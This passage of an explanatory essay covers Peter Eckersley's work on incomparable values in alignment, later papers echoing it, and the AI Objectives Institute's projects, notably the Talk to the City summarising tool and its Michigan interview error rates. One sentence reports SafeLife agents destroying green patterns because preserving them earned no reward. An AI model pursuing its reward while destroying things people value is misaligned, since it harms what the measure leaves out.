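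Their paragraph is also misleading about his argument. It describes his subject as alignment among multiple agents, and its main example is a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow about combining many people's rankings into one. Eckersley mentioned Arrow's theorem only to say that its assumptions might not apply to AI systems. He worried more about conflicts that remain even when nobody disagrees.

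*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) illustrates the difference with an example in which 23 voters rank three options. A majority prefers A to B by 12 votes to 11, B to C by 13 to 10, and C to A by 15 to 8. This is the same cycle as before, but it comes from disagreement between people who each have a consistent ranking. In Arrhenius's theorems, the conflict arises even for one person who holds all the principles. The paper explains that a voting rule can avoid dictators and vetoes if its ranking of A and B may depend partly on how people rank C. Three such rules produce three different winners in the example, but each gives a definite ranking, whereas Eckersley wanted high-stakes systems to avoid definite rankings.

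One confirmed citation dates from after September 2022, though there may well be others. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (April 2026) lists the impossibility paper in its references. Eckersley's argument is relevant to pluralistic alignment, which is the attempt to build AI for people whose values differ. The reference is good evidence that some alignment researchers were still reading his paper more than seven years after he posted it, but it is not enough to credit him with any part of the newer paper's argument.

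Some recent researchers have reached similar conclusions without citing him. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argued that no specification can capture everything that counts as harm, and that AI systems should therefore recognise their own uncertainty and act cautiously. In one example, a hospital system told to minimise harm must choose between five patients with moderate injuries and one with severe injuries. Eckersley might have called these options incomparable. Young instead used information theory, comparing the information in a specification with the information needed to classify every case correctly, without using cycles or rankings. The proof is also weaker than Eckersley's, because it assumes that a specification must lack some information about harm, since harm is defined outside it. That assumption is most of what Young set out to prove. Young wrote that, as far as was known,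 "no one wrote the math down", but Eckersley had written down different mathematics for a closely related conclusion.

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, proposed a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which could act only when its members largely agreed. They wanted to prevent a single philosophical argument from changing a powerful system's values. Their proposal resembles Eckersley's rule that a system should ask for supervision when no option is clearly best, since both make a system hold back in disputed cases. They cited Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem*, but not Eckersley's paper.

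His example with three outcomes would have been useful to Dale and Saad, because it shows that the level of agreement required matters. A parliament whose three members held the three orders in the table would move by majority vote from B to A, from A to C, and from C back to B, without ever settling. If every member had to agree, it would stay where it was. Dale and Saad allowed for either a majority or a consensus, and suggested testing different thresholds.

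Philosophers were writing about incomparable values long before Eckersley, so these similarities are not evidence that his ideas spread without credit. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024), for instance, cites a 1997 collection on the subject edited by the philosopher Ruth Chang. An alignment researcher could easily get the idea of using partial orders from that literature without having heard of Eckersley.

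## The AI Objectives Institute without its founder

AOI was less than two years old when Eckersley died, and his family asked mourners to donate to it in his memory. It was the only AI organisation he had helped found, so his ideas about AI were more likely to last there than anywhere else.

### The founding idea

Eckersley thought that economies and machine learning systems go wrong in similar ways. Both maximise some measure, and both do damage when that measure leaves out something people care about. In machine learning, the SafeLife agents destroyed green patterns because leaving them intact earned no points. Similarly, a factory might save $1 million a year by emptying its waste into a river, which costs the people who fish downstream $3 million. Society loses $2 million a year overall, but the factory still profits because nobody charges it for the lost fish.

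The idea soon met criticism. Around the end of 2021, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term survival, included AOI in a round of grants worth $9.6 million. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the fund's advisers for that round, described the process in *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*. He told a reader in the comments that AOI wanted to bring AI under democratic control and then make it enforce a political agenda. He disliked that agenda and thought nobody should use AI this way, whatever their politics.

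Eckersley replied that AOI was trying hard not to have a political agenda and had probably explained itself badly. Its first publications had focused on what markets leave out, but he did not conclude that anyone should dismantle markets or capitalism. He wanted "an algorithmic approach" to deciding whether and how to add the missing incentives.

He also thought AOI had said too little about the opposite danger, that taxes, subsidies and regulations can backfire. One reason is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people can gain by manipulating it. If inspectors test the river only on weekdays, the factory can empty its tanks on Sundays. Eckersley considered such failures "deeply analogous to AI safety failures". He suspected that the political left and right disagree partly because they start with different estimates of how often markets and governments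 fail. AOI aimed to make both kinds of failure rarer.

Another commenter made the more basic objection that a market, unlike an AI system, has no objective function for designers to rewrite. The commenter described a market as people trading in their own interests, and said it goes wrong when choices that make sense for each of them leave everyone worse off. They also asked how AOI's approach compared with the large economic literature on market and government failure. Eckersley did not reply in the thread.

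This is a good objection. Economists had long proposed taxing pollution, and such a tax changes what each factory owner stands to gain or lose without anyone setting a goal for the market as a whole. The analogy with AI could still be useful if it helped people predict something that economists did not, such as how companies would get round a new rule. AOI later listed a project comparing optimisation in AI and in social systems, "Markets as Learning Optimizers". This was a natural place to look for such predictions, but it is unclear whether it produced any.

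### Leadership and plans after 2022

Eckersley called himself "a co-founder" of AOI, but AOI later described him as its only founder. Colleen McKenzie has served as its executive director, and Brittney Gallagher and Deger Turan also appear repeatedly in its work. It is unclear who took charge in September 2022 or when McKenzie's term began. The Every.org donation page *Ai Objectives Institute* dates AOI's nonprofit status to 2024, well after the family's appeal.

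In February 2023 the AI Objectives Institute (AOI) issued a whitepaper, *A Research Agenda for the Production of a Flourishing Civilization*. According to AOI's post on the Effective Altruism Forum introducing its research, one of the whitepaper's arguments is that people will use AI to change how they organise themselves, so a solution to a problem in technical systems may also work in social systems, and vice versa. This is a more cautious version of Eckersley's founding idea, since it allows for methods to carry over without treating a market as a kind of AI.

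The post's main principle was differential technological development, which means choosing the order in which to develop technologies so that the benefits outweigh the harms. For example, a tool for identifying machine-written text does more good if it arrives before such text is widespread. AOI liked this strategy because it could work without accurate forecasts or direct opposition to companies' existing incentives. AOI also planned to model the problem as a game in which, each round, a civilisation uses a new capability that either strengthens or weakens its ability to use the next one responsibly.

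AOI divided its research into three areas:

- **Sociotechnical alignment:** making both AI systems and the institutions that use them easier to govern.
- **Scalable coordination:** helping large groups to deliberate and cooperate.
- **Human autonomy:** helping people to notice threats from new technology and make their own decisions.

AOI's main project in sociotechnical alignment was the Open Agency Architecture, a design that splits a problem among separate components, some human and some AI. Each component has a limited, vetted job, and people supervise the connections between them. An institution could then replace one component without trusting a whole new system. AOI was building a prototype to show that this design could match a single large model on restricted tasks.

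The programme differed from Eckersley's own research in that AOI planned no technical alignment research except on combining AI with social systems, which would probably have excluded a project like SafeLife. But AOI also wrote that socially beneficial work on present-day AI had "natural continuity" with long-term alignment, which was a reason to work on both AI ethics and AI safety, as Eckersley had.

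The AI Supply Chain Observatory, one of AOI's smaller projects, aimed to give early warning of supply chain disruptions and find their causes.

### Talk to the City

AOI's best-documented project is Talk to the City, an open-source program that uses a language model to turn many people's comments into a report. AOI dates the program's design to February 2023, five months after Eckersley's death, and does not list him among the seven people it credits. AOI meant the program for unions, government agencies and other groups whose leaders do not know in advance which issues matter most to their members. A multiple-choice survey limits people to answers its writer thought of. Open questions avoid this, but paying analysts to read the replies is expensive. A Talk to the City report on about 100 paragraph-long replies usually cost less than $10.

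The AI Objectives Institute's *Process Card* (2024) explains how the program works. Suppose a union asks its members how to improve their working conditions, and one replies that the night shift is always two people short and the rota app keeps crashing.

1. The organiser collects the replies, which can be text, audio or video, and uploads them in a spreadsheet.
2. The organiser can edit the prompts, which are the written instructions to the language model.
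3. The model extracts separate claims from each reply. This member has made two, that the night shift needs more staff and that the app is unreliable.
4. The model sorts similar claims into topics and subtopics, such as "staffing" and "night shifts", and merges duplicates.
5. The program counts how many people discussed each topic, and the model suggests why groups of respondents disagree.
6. The organiser publishes a report with summaries, the claims under each topic and quotations from the replies that support them.

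The quotations are the main safeguard, because readers can compare a summary with what people said. In its forum post, AOI had described a riskier version, in which a chatbot would represent each group of opinions as if in a citizens' assembly. Readers could easily mistake text the chatbot made up for the group's views.

The prompts are a weaker point. An organiser can edit them to suggest the main topics, set the number of topics and decide how readily the model merges similar claims. If it merges them too readily, a request for more night staff and a request for more *experienced* night staff could become a single claim, and the second member's point would be lost. AOI designed the program for leaders who want to avoid imposing their own view of the issues, but a leader who edits the prompts can still impose it, perhaps without noticing.

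### The Michigan interviews

AOI tested Talk to the City on interviews with formerly incarcerated people in Michigan. In a recorded conversation about the project, Gallagher said they were returning to society after 20 years and that many had trouble just finding housing. Technology had also changed while they were incarcerated. As one man's mother drove him home, he saw someone at a bus stop who seemed to be talking to himself, presumably on a phone headset.

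*Using AI to Give People a Voice*, nishio's summary of AOI's case study, describes how AOI worked with the nonprofit Silent Cry and analysed video interviews. The report identified digital skills, employment and housing discrimination as common problems, and was a way to put people's experiences directly before policymakers. Gallagher spoke of continuing the conversation in Ohio and New York. It is unclear whether any official changed a policy because of the report.

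The model extracted 529 claims from the interviews. Reviewers found that 26 of them (4.91%) were inaccurate, were in the wrong category or had to be removed. After corrections, 15 claims (2.84%) were removed. The interviewer also thought the topics and subtopics made sense.

These are good results for such a cheap method, but they cover only the claims that the model extracted. Overlooking something that several people said would not raise the error rate. AOI also gave the number of claims but not the number of people interviewed, so a reader of the process card cannot tell how many people's experiences the claims represent. Some faults are not factual errors, such as the model's use of the word "convict", which went against the norms of the community it was describing.

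AOI disclosed many of the program's limits. Across its reports up to May 2024, as many as 10% of the extracted opinions repeated others or appeared under the wrong topic, and AOI said these errors could occasionally mislead readers. It wanted people to treat the reports as "accurate but not precise", and it ruled out uses such as voting, where every response must be counted correctly. In its forum post, it had also acknowledged the risk of relying too much on language models and said it would begin with small experiments to find where they failed.

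By 2024 AOI was comparing Talk to the City with older software that groups texts by topic. This comparison would show whether a language model was worth using, but a better test for omissions would be to have people read the same interviews independently and list the main points.

Even a perfect summary would depend on who had answered, and that depends partly on who has the time and confidence to reply. AOI assumed that organisers could reach a representative sample, which is hard to do with people who have just left prison. The program also gives participants little chance to respond to one another, so it records opinions that might have changed in discussion.

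Turan and others had larger ambitions for this kind of tool. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) claims that the most powerful systems today are institutions such as governments and companies, and argues that such systems should act to align the future with "the will of humanity". That is close to Eckersley's idea that economies have alignment problems too. But collecting opinions cannot settle the conflicts in his impossibility paper, which arise even when everyone agrees on the principles. Talk to the City does report disagreements without ranking the options, which fits his case for leaving some comparisons open. However, AOI's account of the program does not trace it to that paper.

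### The emphasis on incentives

AOI was still active in 2026. Reletter's directory entry *AOI's Newsletter* lists issues from June 2025 and February 2026. It is less clear which projects were still running, but AOI's descriptions of itself show that its emphasis changed.

An older description of the institute, in the Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Objectives Institute*, presents it as a research lab that wants AI and future economic systems to have "genuine human objectives at their core", with the help of public input and cooperation. The current description on Every.org keeps that phrase but opens with "decoding and realigning the incentives that determine AI futures" and lists "free markets" alongside public input and cooperation as a means. The institute advertises for economists, engineers and writers on its own website.

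Incentives matter for AI even when no company has the wrong goal. Two companies might both prefer to test a new model for longer, but if each expects the other to release first, both will hurry. Changing the goals of their AI systems would not help. The commenter had accused Eckersley of overlooking this kind of failure, so AOI's current wording answers the objection better than its original wording about objective functions did. AOI may have changed its wording for other reasons.

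Marnette, a researcher at AOI, proposed a project on modelling incentives with MetaGov, a group that studies digital governance. He pointed out that historians already examine the incentives of powerful people to explain their decisions, and journalists examine those of large companies to uncover collusion.

Eckersley had been interested in this subject too. He had written about adding "missing incentives" to markets, and Esben Kran remembered discussing incentives with him. His successors seem to have introduced the use of language models to gather public opinion, and to have decided to leave most technical alignment research to others. They have still published with researchers who do it. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, by Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, has 14 authors, including McKenzie, Turan and Marnette as well as Victoria Krakovna, one of the safety researchers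 who had paid tribute to Eckersley on Twitter.
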